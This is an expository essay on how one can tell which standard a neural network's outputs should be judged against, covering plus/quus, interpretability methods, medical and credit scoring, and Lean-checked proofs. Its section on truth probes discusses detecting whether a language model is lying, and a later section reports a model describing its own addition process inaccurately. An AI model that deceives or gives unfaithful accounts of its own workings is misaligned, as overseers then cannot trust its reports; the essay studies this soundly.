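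Random tests are more likely to exclude a rival standard the more often it differs from the intended one. A function that differs from addition on a proportion f of the sums at a given length will pass 20 random tests with probability (1 − f)²⁰, which falls below 5 per cent when f exceeds about 14 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol's 20 correct sums at 100 digits are therefore strong evidence only against functions that differ from addition on more than about one 100-digit sum in seven. Thousands of tests would greatly reduce that proportion, but not to zero.

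It is better to test every case when there are few enough, as with the small network and numbers below 100. Any rival standard that still fits the outputs would then differ only on inputs outside that range.

For models that read their own earlier steps, Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests is enough. The proof constructs a model that only has to copy a symbol forward at each step, but contains a component that pushes it towards a wrong symbol more strongly as the text grows. At step i, the strength of this push, as a fraction of the push towards the right symbol, is

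4(i + 2) / (c + 2i + 6)

where c is a number that the designer can choose. If c is 2,005, the ratio is 4,012/4,013 at step 1,001 and 4,016/4,015 at step 1,002. The model is right for 1,001 steps and then wrong. Anyone who tests it for longer can be given another model with a larger c. This is quus built into a working mechanism. It shows that such models are possible, not that training is likely to produce them, and a bias towards simple functions may make them rare.

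Mohsenvand also proved that a finite test can be enough if each step uses only a small, fixed part of the problem. His system, also called Sketchpad, gives a small model one column of a sum at a time. A column holds a possible carry and two digits or blanks, which allows 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 cases. Ordinary code moves from column to column and records the model's outputs. If the model is right in all 242 cases and the code works properly, the system adds numbers of any length correctly. The model passed all 242 cases and another 2,204 for other operations, and Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in a set on which GPT-6.1 Sol had made three errors.

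This comes as close as a behavioural test can to ruling out every rival description of what a system does. But it doesn't settle which function the system ought to compute, because Mohsenvand used addition to write the table of correct outputs for those 242 cases.

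## What examining a network's internals can show

Suppose a network has passed every addition test on numbers below 57. It might still contain a component that checks whether either number is 57 or more and, if so, replaces the sum with 5. Engineers who found that component would know, before anyone entered 68 + 57, that the network computes quus. If they instead found a mechanism that treats all numbers alike, they could expect the answer 125. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the internal processes that produce a network's outputs, hope to use such findings to determine which rule a network follows.

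Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that researchers can record and alter a network's activity more precisely than anyone can a brain's. This access should reveal what a network does and how, but it is less clear whether it could also reveal what the network *ought* to do.

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's internal activity. Chalmers describes an example from 2023, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on Othello, a game played with black and white tiles. They trained probes to detect, from the network's activity alone, whether a particular square had a black tile. The probes succeeded, so the activity carried information about the board.

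This is a weak result by itself, because almost everything carries information about something. Heart rate, for example, carries information about how excited a person is (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Use and usability*). As with the classifier's unit that responded to both dogs and noise, a correlation doesn't determine a single content for the state or explain how the state could be wrong.

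A complex probe may also perform computations that the network doesn't. For example, the signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify an object, but identifying it takes much more processing, which a powerful probe might do itself. Researchers therefore often use *linear* probes, which can only compare a weighted sum of the activity with a threshold.

To test whether a network uses the information, researchers change its internal activity and watch the output. In the Othello experiment, they changed the pattern for a black tile on a square to that for a white one, and the network then produced moves that were legal with a white tile there. This is much better evidence that the network represents the board than finding the information inside it.

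Interventions can also give mixed results. Chalmers describes work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer with the Eiffel Tower. The edit affected more than the one completion, but less than we would expect if the model had come to believe that the tower was in Rome.

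### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* uses such interventions to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. For example, the schoolbook method for adding two-digit numbers includes working out the carry, which is 0 for 23 + 45 and 1 for 17 + 38. Using the carry from 17 + 38 when adding 23 + 45 would give 78 instead of 68.

Researchers can try to produce the same mistake in a network. They run it on 17 + 38, copy the activity that they think stores the carry, and paste it into a run on 23 + 45. If the output changes to 78, the network has behaved as the algorithm would. They repeat this with many pairs of sums and report how often the two agree. For a perfect match, every intervention *i* on the network must satisfy

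τ(network after *i*) = algorithm after ω(*i*)

where τ translates the network's states into values in the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

A network may not store the carry in any one neuron. Two neurons with activity *a* and *b* might store it in their sum. Researchers therefore look for an *alignment map*, which redescribes the activity without losing information. A simple one replaces *a* and *b* with *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*.

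Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects have the same relation within them, where the objects in each pair are either the same or different. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. In earlier work, researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of neurons in a network that had learned the task. Geiger and colleagues found a match after rotating the space of the neurons' activity, which is a redescription of the same kind as sums and differences.

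### How networks add

Addition by neural networks is best understood in small networks that add on a dial, where 8 + 6 = 2 if the dial has twelve numbers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways such networks do this.

In the *clock* algorithm, the network represents each number as an angle. On a twelve-hour dial, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

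The *pizza* algorithm takes a different route. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets it out in steps. The network averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives the point halfway between them. For 8 and 6, this point lies in the direction of 210°. The network then doubles the angle, which again gives 420°, or 2. Finally, it gives each candidate answer *c* a score:

score(*c*) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

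Here *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The second factor is largest when *c* is the correct answer. The first factor, which the clock algorithm lacks, depends on how far apart the two numbers are. If they are on opposite sides of the dial, like 9 and 3, the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no direction, so every candidate scores zero. The networks use several dials with different spacings, so two numbers that are opposite on one dial may not be opposite on another.

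Small changes in a network's design can switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other, and many networks run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once. But both algorithms compute the same function, whereas plus and quus are different functions. Someone who wanted to know only whether a network adds correctly could therefore ignore which algorithm it uses.

Whether clock and pizza networks use two different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4. In one pizza network, a group of neurons responds to numbers spaced about 3.93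 apart, which gives roughly the remainder on division by 4. Other groups use other spacings, and together the groups determine the answer.

Large language models seem to add in a less orderly way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that they use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range, and make the answers that fit it more likely. No single neuron adds, but together they usually make the correct sum the most likely answer. If this is right, there may be no component we could identify as the model's rule for addition, and we should expect errors wherever the heuristics combine poorly.

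Anthropic's researchers traced a similar division of labour in 2025, when they examined how one of the company's Claude models answered 36 + 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, the sum must too, and any estimate between 90 and 100 is enough to select 95. One way to test this mechanism would be to check whether the model gives answers that are wrong by a multiple of ten when its estimates are less accurate.

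### Many algorithms for one network

These studies assume that a successful match reveals the algorithm a network uses. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that researchers can match almost any network to any algorithm for its task if they may use any alignment map.

The proof assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, that different inputs produce different states in every layer, and that every output can be reached from some state in each layer. It also assumes that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps and performs the task correctly. Because each input produces its own state, the map can work like a lookup table, relabeling the states so that one part of the new description always holds the value the algorithm would have at that point. When researchers swap that part between runs, the map converts the result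 into a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires.

Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm works out whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. A complex map matched this algorithm perfectly to language models that still had random weights and could not do the task, so the map itself must have learned it.

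The theorem requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs, so it cannot match a network that answers 125 for 68 + 57 to an algorithm for quus, which answers 5. It leaves open how the network gets its answers. But the outputs have to match only on the inputs that researchers test. If they use only numbers below 57, algorithms for quus and addition give the same outputs. The quus algorithm's check for larger numbers then always gives the result "no", so copying activity from one such sum to another cannot show whether the network contains that step.

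Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a similar problem by counting, which suggests that the freedom of the maps is not the only cause. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every *circuit*, meaning every part of it that connects inputs to the output. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

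They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched them. For example, one can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Both algorithms passed every intervention test, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

When the researchers enlarged each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but neither this nor preferring simpler explanations narrowed it to one.

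Some of this variety is harmless. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, but a network might contain redundant copies of an algorithm. Cases in which different algorithms fit the same network are harder to dismiss. Researchers normally don't find such cases because they propose one algorithm and stop looking once it matches.

### Restricting the mappings

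The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. In the experiments with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and they matched better roughly as the model improved at the task. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot support this impression with an argument.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show that linear maps can mislead too. An ordinary English model writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Suppose someone adds a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. A suitable linear map can make the model seem to use gender to choose the verb.

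An example with invented numbers shows how. The extra neuron's value *g* is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the value *n* that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The map describes the model's state by *g* + *n* and *g* − *n*.

| Run | *g* | *n* | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
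| First run, with the sum from the second | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Swapping the sum changes *n* from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are" after "The man next to the counter". The map created this apparent effect of gender on the verb by mixing two quantities that the model keeps apart. Here the effect can be recognised as spurious because the model still writes "is" after "woman" without the intervention. A spurious step that agreed with the model's ordinary behaviour would be harder to detect. The researchers found features of this kind in real language models, both for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition.

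A more principled restriction would allow only maps that preserve the meaning of interventions. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, suppose that researchers have already divided a network's activity into blocks, one for each concept. They prove that one can redescribe the activity within each block, and rearrange the positions, without breaking any match between blocks and concepts. Any map that mixes blocks in another way breaks at least one possible match. Researchers can use this result to identify safe maps once they have the right blocks, but they need another way to determine which blocks are right.

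Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. They argue that most of these matches explain very little, because people seldom want to explain only behaviour they have already seen. A useful match should help predict what the network will do with new inputs. A child who compares faces using a general "same or different" step should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down. Similarly, if a network uses a general comparison to determine whether a price lies between two others, the match should still work when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

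This is the best of the proposed restrictions, and it would exclude some of the strangest maps. One map failed when Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested it on sentences with names that were not in its training data. The restriction also does not assume that addition is correct, because it tests whether the match predicts what the network does. But for the same reason, it can only help us choose between accounts of the network's behaviour. A correct account of a quus network would successfully predict an output of 5 for 68 + 57.

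Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there must be one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism. This approach makes sense for the clock and pizza networks, since the account in terms of remainders covers both. It helps less with two XOR algorithms that specify different intermediate steps at the same level of description.

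### How a network could misrepresent something

If an internal state has determinate content, it must be possible for that state to be wrong. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that almost always follows the algorithm for comparing two pairs. For one pair of different objects, the network enters the internal state it normally has for identical objects and gives the wrong answer. It is natural to say the state misrepresents the objects as the same.

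But another algorithm, identical to the first except that it treats this one pair as the same, fits the network better. By the strict definition, the network implements this second algorithm, and by that algorithm's standard it has made no mistake. To say that the network misrepresented the pair, we have to prefer the algorithm that fits it less well. This is the same kind of choice as the one between plus and quus, but it concerns the network's internal steps instead of its outputs.

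Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring the less exact algorithm. It may be simpler, and simpler accounts may predict more. Or the larger system may tend to correct the odd response as an error, which would make this algorithm an ideal the network is approaching. The second reason is promising for systems that keep learning, but a network with fixed weights isn't approaching anything. If its engineers resume training, how it changes depends on the examples they choose.

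Engineers who examined the small adding network would still have to choose between addition and quus as the standard of correctness. Suppose they found one component that produces 125 for 68 + 57 and another that replaces it with 5. If they switched off the second component, the network would add correctly. That component could be a defect in a network that adds, but an engineer who wanted a quus machine could have built the same network, since quus is addition with an exception. The engineers can learn from the mechanism how to obtain correct sums, but not whether the 5 was a mistake.

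### Reading digits from connections

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tests whether a network's own structure can determine what its parts represent. A computer file can be decoded as a picture or as sound, and nothing in the file makes either decoding correct. Lässig asks whether the connections within a network allow fewer interpretations of its parts.

He trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each digit. He then shuffled the ten output neurons and tried to work out which was which from their connections alone. For each network, he made a ten-by-ten table showing how similar each pair of neurons' incoming weights were. He averaged the tables of five networks in which he knew each neuron's digit to make a reference table. For each of ten other networks, he searched all 3,628,800 orderings of the neurons for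 the one that best matched the reference table. In a second method, he trained a decoder on the tables of 800 networks.

| Training of the networks | Correct by matching | Correct by trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 10% |
| Standard | 38% | about 25% |
| With dropout | 100% | about 75% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. *Dropout* is a training technique that randomly switches off neurons, here a fifth of those in the hidden layers, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one neuron. Networks with and without dropout classified the digits about equally well.

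The method needs enough neurons to form a distinctive pattern. With only two output neurons it did no better than chance, because the similarity between them is the same in either order. Swapping them therefore leaves the table unchanged, much as swapping 0 and 1 leaves an electronic gate's voltages unchanged. With ten neurons, the pattern was asymmetric enough to rule out every wrong ordering in the dropout networks.

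One objection is that the reference networks bring in the standard from outside. Lässig replies that his methods discover structure, whereas an arbitrary file format imposes it. He is right that the pattern belongs to the networks, because it recurs in separately trained networks, even ones of different shapes, and is absent from untrained ones.

The labels, however, come from outside. If a second laboratory exchanged the names "3" and "8" throughout its training data, its networks would have the same pattern of similarities with the two names reversed. If Lässig used those networks as his reference, he would call the neuron for threes "8". The structure shows which neurons in different networks correspond to each other, but what they stand for comes from the people who labelled the reference networks.

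Lässig measures ambiguity by the uncertainty that remains about the interpretation *I* once the representation *R* is known, written H(*I* | *R*). With ten equally likely digits, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and for the dropout networks it falls to zero, but only among those ten candidates. Suppose that, under a rival standard, a neuron stands for threes written before 2050 and eights written afterwards. All the training images for both the reference and test networks fit either standard, so comparing the networks could not favour one over the other. Lässig acknowledges that he takes the context for granted, including the kind of data and what the decoder is meant to find, though he expects that a more general decoder could infer much of this.

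The result for standard networks is also a problem for the idea that structure fixes content. Their output neurons sort digits just as well as the dropout networks' neurons do, and anyone can find the neuron that responds to threes by showing the network some threes. The 38 per cent therefore seems to measure how much the method can recover from the connections rather than how determinate the neurons' content is.

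### Probes for truth

Some researchers hope to use probes to test whether a language model "believes" its outputs. They collect true and false statements, record the model's activity as it processes each one, and train a probe to separate the two groups. If the model later outputs a statement that the probe classes as false, the model may be lying. Williams and colleagues trace this approach to 2023 work by Azaria and Mitchell and by Burns and colleagues, who showed that probes could often identify whether a statement was true.

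Truth usually coincides with other properties that a probe might detect. Most true statements in a typical collection are also commonly made, found in reference books, and believed by the person who labelled them. Suppose 950 statements in a collection of 1,000 are either true and widely accepted or false and widely rejected. A probe that detected only popular opinion would classify 95 per cent of the collection correctly, but its high score would be little evidence that the model distinguishes truth from popularity.

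Researchers can test the probe on the other 50 statements, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia (if enough people believe it). This is the same strategy as entering 68 + 57, and it can rule out popular opinion as an explanation of the probe's success, but not every alternative. For example, the probe may track what experts say, and labelled statements on which experts are wrong will be hard to find because the labels usually depend on experts.

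The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also objected that the early probes did not generalise well to new kinds of statements, and that a state carrying information about truth is not a belief unless the model uses it. Williams and colleagues report that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded in 2024 with new sets of statements and with interventions that changed the model's outputs. These are improvements, but the work on parasite features is a reason for caution. A map might join a direction that separates true statements from false ones to an unrelated direction that makes the model answer "yes". The intervention would then change the answer even if the model never used the first direction to decide its answer.

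Philosophers usually define lying as asserting something one doesn't believe, so even a reliable truth probe could not detect lies by itself. A model is not lying when it writes a false line for a character in a novel or simply makes an error. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that internal states can be more or less like beliefs, depending on how well they meet several requirements. This avoids having to classify each state as either a belief or a mere correlation, but it also means there may be no definite answer against which to check a probe's result.

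### Models' reports about themselves

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from what researchers find by tracing its activity. Anthropic's researchers traced how a model added 36 and 59 and found that it combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the addition, its answer described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

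The model's description of adding 36 and 59 was wrong as an account of the process inside the model but right as an account of how people do it, so whether it was correct depends on which of these it described. It is also the explanation that a reader of arithmetic textbooks would expect. Training on human text rewards accurate descriptions of the human method. That text doesn't record what happens inside the model, so training on it doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions of the model's own process.

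An accurate self-description does not by itself show that a model has access to its own states. A model trained on text about language models could describe itself correctly the way a doctor can describe a patient's liver. Williams and colleagues note that early studies of models' self-knowledge did not rule this out. Felix Binder and colleagues later designed a better test, which asked whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. If it does, the advantage must come from something the second model didn't learn from those outputs.

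Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a more direct method in 2025, altering a model's internal activity and testing whether the model could report on it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald distinguish a model's ability to notice that something has interfered with its activity from its ability to identify what the added activity represents. According to Williams and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald argue that Lindsey's results establish only the first ability.

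It is hard to show that a model can report on its own internal states. Suppose researchers add a pattern of activity that they associate with the ocean, and the model reports a thought about the ocean. The pattern may just make the model more likely to write about oceans, whatever it is asked. Scoring the report as correct also assumes that the pattern means "ocean". The researchers presumably chose the pattern because it occurs when the model reads about oceans, so their standard of correctness is based on a correlation.

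These problems matter most when people treat a model's reports as evidence about whether it is conscious or has feelings. If a model writes that it is afraid, the report should change our opinion only to the extent that the model would be more likely to write this if it were afraid than if it were not.

Human writing is full of expressions of fear, so a model that imitates it well may report fear whether or not it feels any. If the probability of such a report is 0.90 when the model feels fear and 0.89 when it doesn't, the report barely changes the odds that the model feels fear. A denial also barely changes the odds if developers have trained the model to deny having feelings.

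Better experiments could make such reports more informative. If a model produced the sentence "I am afraid" only when a certain internal state was present, and researchers had ruled out the wording of the prompt as an explanation, the report would be good evidence of that state, but not yet of fear. The word "afraid" may have its ordinary English meaning in the model's output, since the model learned it from people who use it that way. If so, the report is true only if the state is fear, and a reliable connection between the state and the word cannot establish that. A person could learn to say "afraid" whenever a thermometer reads above 30°, and the reports would reliably indicate the temperature without showing that the person felt fear.

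## Systems in use that are scored against more than one standard

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital uses a learned model to flag 100 of its 1,000 patients for extra care. A year later, the staff compare the flagged patients with the 100 who cost the most to treat and with the 100 who were the most seriously ill. The flagged patients divide as follows.

| Flagged patients | Among the 100 sickest | Not among the 100 sickest |
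|---|---|---|
| Among the 100 costliest | 40 | 30 |
| Not among the 100 costliest | 5 | 25 |

Seventy of the 100 flags were right by the standard of cost, and 45 were right by the standard of illness. The choice of standard makes no difference for 65 patients, since 40 flags were right by both and 25 were wrong by both. The other 35 flags were right by one standard and wrong by the other.

Plus and quus give the same answer for every sum that anyone has done, but scoring by cost and scoring by illness already give different results for past patients. Anyone with both sets of records can count the differences. The staff still have to decide which of the 35 flags were mistakes, and they couldn't work that out from a complete list of the model's outputs.

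### A health score trained on costs

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial score that health systems use to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The score's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict what patients would cost.

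The researchers compared 6,079 patients at a large academic hospital who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. The score treated the two groups alike when judged by cost, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But it did not treat them alike when judged by illness. At the 97th percentile of the score, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

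*Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints the study for students alongside an article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, who explain that Black patients' costs have been lower because systemic racism has made it harder for them to get treatment. In the study, Black patients averaged 1.90 active conditions and $8,442 in annual costs, while White patients averaged 1.20 and $7,540. That comes to about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. The comparison is crude because some conditions cost much more to treat than others, but it shows how an accurate forecast of spending can understate illness.

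To find out how much this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a different way of choosing patients. They repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it who had more chronic conditions, until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected for extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

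The number of chronic conditions is itself a stand-in for need. A condition appears in the records only if somebody has diagnosed it, so this measure could also miss illness in patients with poor access to doctors. Health systems also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme, which may not be true. Someone could therefore score the same flags against cost, recorded illness, need or benefit, and the 46.5 per cent figure applies only to recorded illness.

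### X-rays, grades and pain

In medicine, the reference standard for a new test is usually another test or a doctor's judgement. For osteoarthritis of the knee, it is often the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which a clinician assigns from an X-ray.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the work of Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) as its case study. They used a different standard, training a network to predict from a knee X-ray alone how much pain the patient reported in that knee. They trained and developed the network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 others.

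Black patients reported more pain than other patients, a gap of 10.6 points on the pain scale. The gap was still 9.7 points among patients whom radiologists had given the same grade, but 6.1 among patients with the same network score, so the grades accounted for 9 per cent of the gap and the network's scores for 43 per cent. This is good evidence that X-rays show some sources of pain that the grades leave out, perhaps because doctors developed the grading system decades ago in white British populations. If the researchers had trained the network to copy the grades, they would have counted it as an error whenever the network detected one of those sources.

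Pain is an imperfect standard as well. The network's scores accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in reported pain, and the grades for 10 per cent. Stress and other causes outside the knee also affect how much pain people feel. Pierson and colleagues describe the network's output both as a prediction of pain and as a measure of the severity of the disease. If a patient has a healthy knee and severe pain, a low score is wrong as a prediction of pain but may be right as a measure of severity.

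Doctors are more likely to offer surgery to patients whose X-rays look worse, so the choice of standard could affect treatment. Under a simulated rule that required both severe pain and severe disease, 11 per cent of Black patients' knees would have qualified for possible replacement based on the grades, and 22 per cent based on the network's scores. The study could not test whether the additional patients would have benefited from surgery.

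Clinicians' grades are perfect by definition when they are the reference standard, but they score much lower when tested against pain or physical function. *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation* tested grades against both in 359 people aged 71 to 80. The clinicians' grades scored between 0.65 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one person with pain and one without, the person with pain would have the higher grade about two times in three, counting a tie as half. Among women, a network's grades did about as well as the clinicians'.

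A reference standard can also mislead when everyone agrees about what it should measure. Suppose there is a fact about whether each knee is diseased, that the standard is right in 90 per cent of cases and a network in 95 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the proportion of cases in which they agree is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

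The network would appear to be 86 per cent accurate, although it is better than the standard. Another network that copied the standard, mistakes included, would appear perfect. A better test for the disease would solve this problem of evidence, but it would not settle whether the output should match the disease or the pain.

### People who label the same case differently

Many reference standards combine the judgements of several people. If three out of five people think the comment "Nice parking, grandad" is insulting, developers commonly record that answer and discard the other two. This works well if the other two people misread the comment. But they may come from a place where such teasing is common, and know how a reader there would take it.

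If a model gives the comment a 60 per cent chance of being insulting, its prediction exactly matches the split among these labellers. Scored against the majority answer, the same prediction is correct but underconfident. The developers' decision to take a vote also affects what the model learns. Training on all five answers pushes the model's probability towards 0.6, as with the mixed texts about Canberra and Sydney, while training on the majority answer alone pushes it towards 1.

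Clinicians can disagree in the same way about X-rays. One may give more weight to bony growths and another to the narrowing of the joint, when both signs are present. To find out whether a disagreement comes from carelessness, developers can ask the same people again and have them explain their answers. Careless mistakes should mostly disappear. If each group repeats its answers for the same reasons, the groups are probably using different standards, though people can also repeat a mistake consistently, as with Smith's failure to carry.

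### Proofs checked by computer

In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check a proof against an exact standard. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of the software, called the kernel, checks the logic, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. Once the formal statement is fixed, the only standard is whether the proof establishes it, so there are no rival standards like cost and illness to choose between.

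Most readers, however, want to know whether somebody has proved the theorem as stated in words. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for people trying to interpret announcements of Lean-checked proofs, shows how a formal statement can differ from that theorem. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The post gives Lean code that looks like this theorem but covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. A misstatement that is true but easier to prove than the original would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept its proof.

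A formal statement can also cover only part of a paper. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of the theorems it published in October 2026, and Xena counts about 38 cases in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper.

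How hard a statement is to check has little to do with the length of its proof. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines. But Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* points out that the statement of the hypothesis fits on one line and uses a definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) says that the Lean and Mathlib communities separately checked that this definition matches the accepted one. By contrast, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones carefully, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that they are right. This makes sense, because the theorem says that a certain list of groups is complete. If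 a faulty definition had removed a group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof of it would pass.

A proof can also differ from its Lean version even when the statements match. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original expression equals 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, but ChatGPT wrote a correct proof based on the right factors. Lean therefore confirmed the theorem but not the original argument.

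Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One step in the written proof relies on four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding step in Lean needs five. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore secure, but the written proof still needs to be checked separately.

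Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every piece of mathematical writing. This is no reason to doubt a particular one-line statement that experts have read.

Sometimes a written rule settles whether a formal result is the one people wanted. OpenAI's model produced a Lean-checked proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. "Existence" can mean more than one thing here, but the official description of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem excludes a weak kind unless the proof also establishes certain further properties. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the model proved only the excluded kind. If so, the proof is correct but does not solve the existence part of the prize problem.

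### What makes an output mean "high risk"

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use the example of a bank to raise the same problem. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and an imagined neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. The bank turns her down as high risk. The network's designers had trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor. Lucie wants to know why the number on the screen is an assessment of her creditworthiness at all.

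Cappelen and Dever start from Kripke's account of names. They propose that training connects SmartCredit's output to the world, as a name's history does for the name. On their view, the output means "high risk" because people labelled the training cases as high or low risk and the training procedure rewarded the network for matching those labels.

Mistakes in the labels complicate this. Suppose a programmer, Pat, trains a network on thousands of past borrowers labelled by whether they defaulted, but wrongly marks three who repaid as high risk. The network's output means "high risk or one of those three people" if its meaning is whatever the cases with that label have in common, but "high risk" if its meaning is what Pat intended the label to mean. Pat might also invent some borrowers to enlarge the training set. Nobody can check whether an invented borrower would have defaulted, so the network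 may be learning what Pat thinks a risky borrower looks like.

Cappelen and Dever suggest that the penalty used in training could also affect what a network's output means. Suppose the network gives a 1 per cent chance of default to someone who then defaults. One common penalty squares the error, giving 0.99², or about 0.98. Another takes the negative logarithm of the probability, which in base 10 gives 2. If the network had given a chance of 0.1 per cent, the squared penalty would be only about 2 per cent larger, but the logarithmic penalty would rise by half, from 2 to 3. Training with the logarithmic penalty therefore discourages confident mistakes more strongly. If a network trained this way often makes such mistakes about bitcoin speculators, they suggest, its output might come to mean "a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk borrower of another kind".

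This is less worrying than it looks, because both penalties favour the true probability. If a proportion q of similar applicants default and the network gives each of them a probability of p, the average squared penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q, as the logarithmic penalty was in the Canberra example. The penalties pull a network in different directions only where it cannot get the probabilities right.

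When several theories of content remain candidates, Cappelen and Dever recommend the one that gives people interpreting the outputs the most knowledge. What an output means can then depend on how people use it. A bank that already refuses all bitcoin speculators would learn more about everyone else by reading the output as "high risk". A bank that lends to speculators has some reason to read it as "bitcoin speculator" instead, because that is true of more of the people the network flags.

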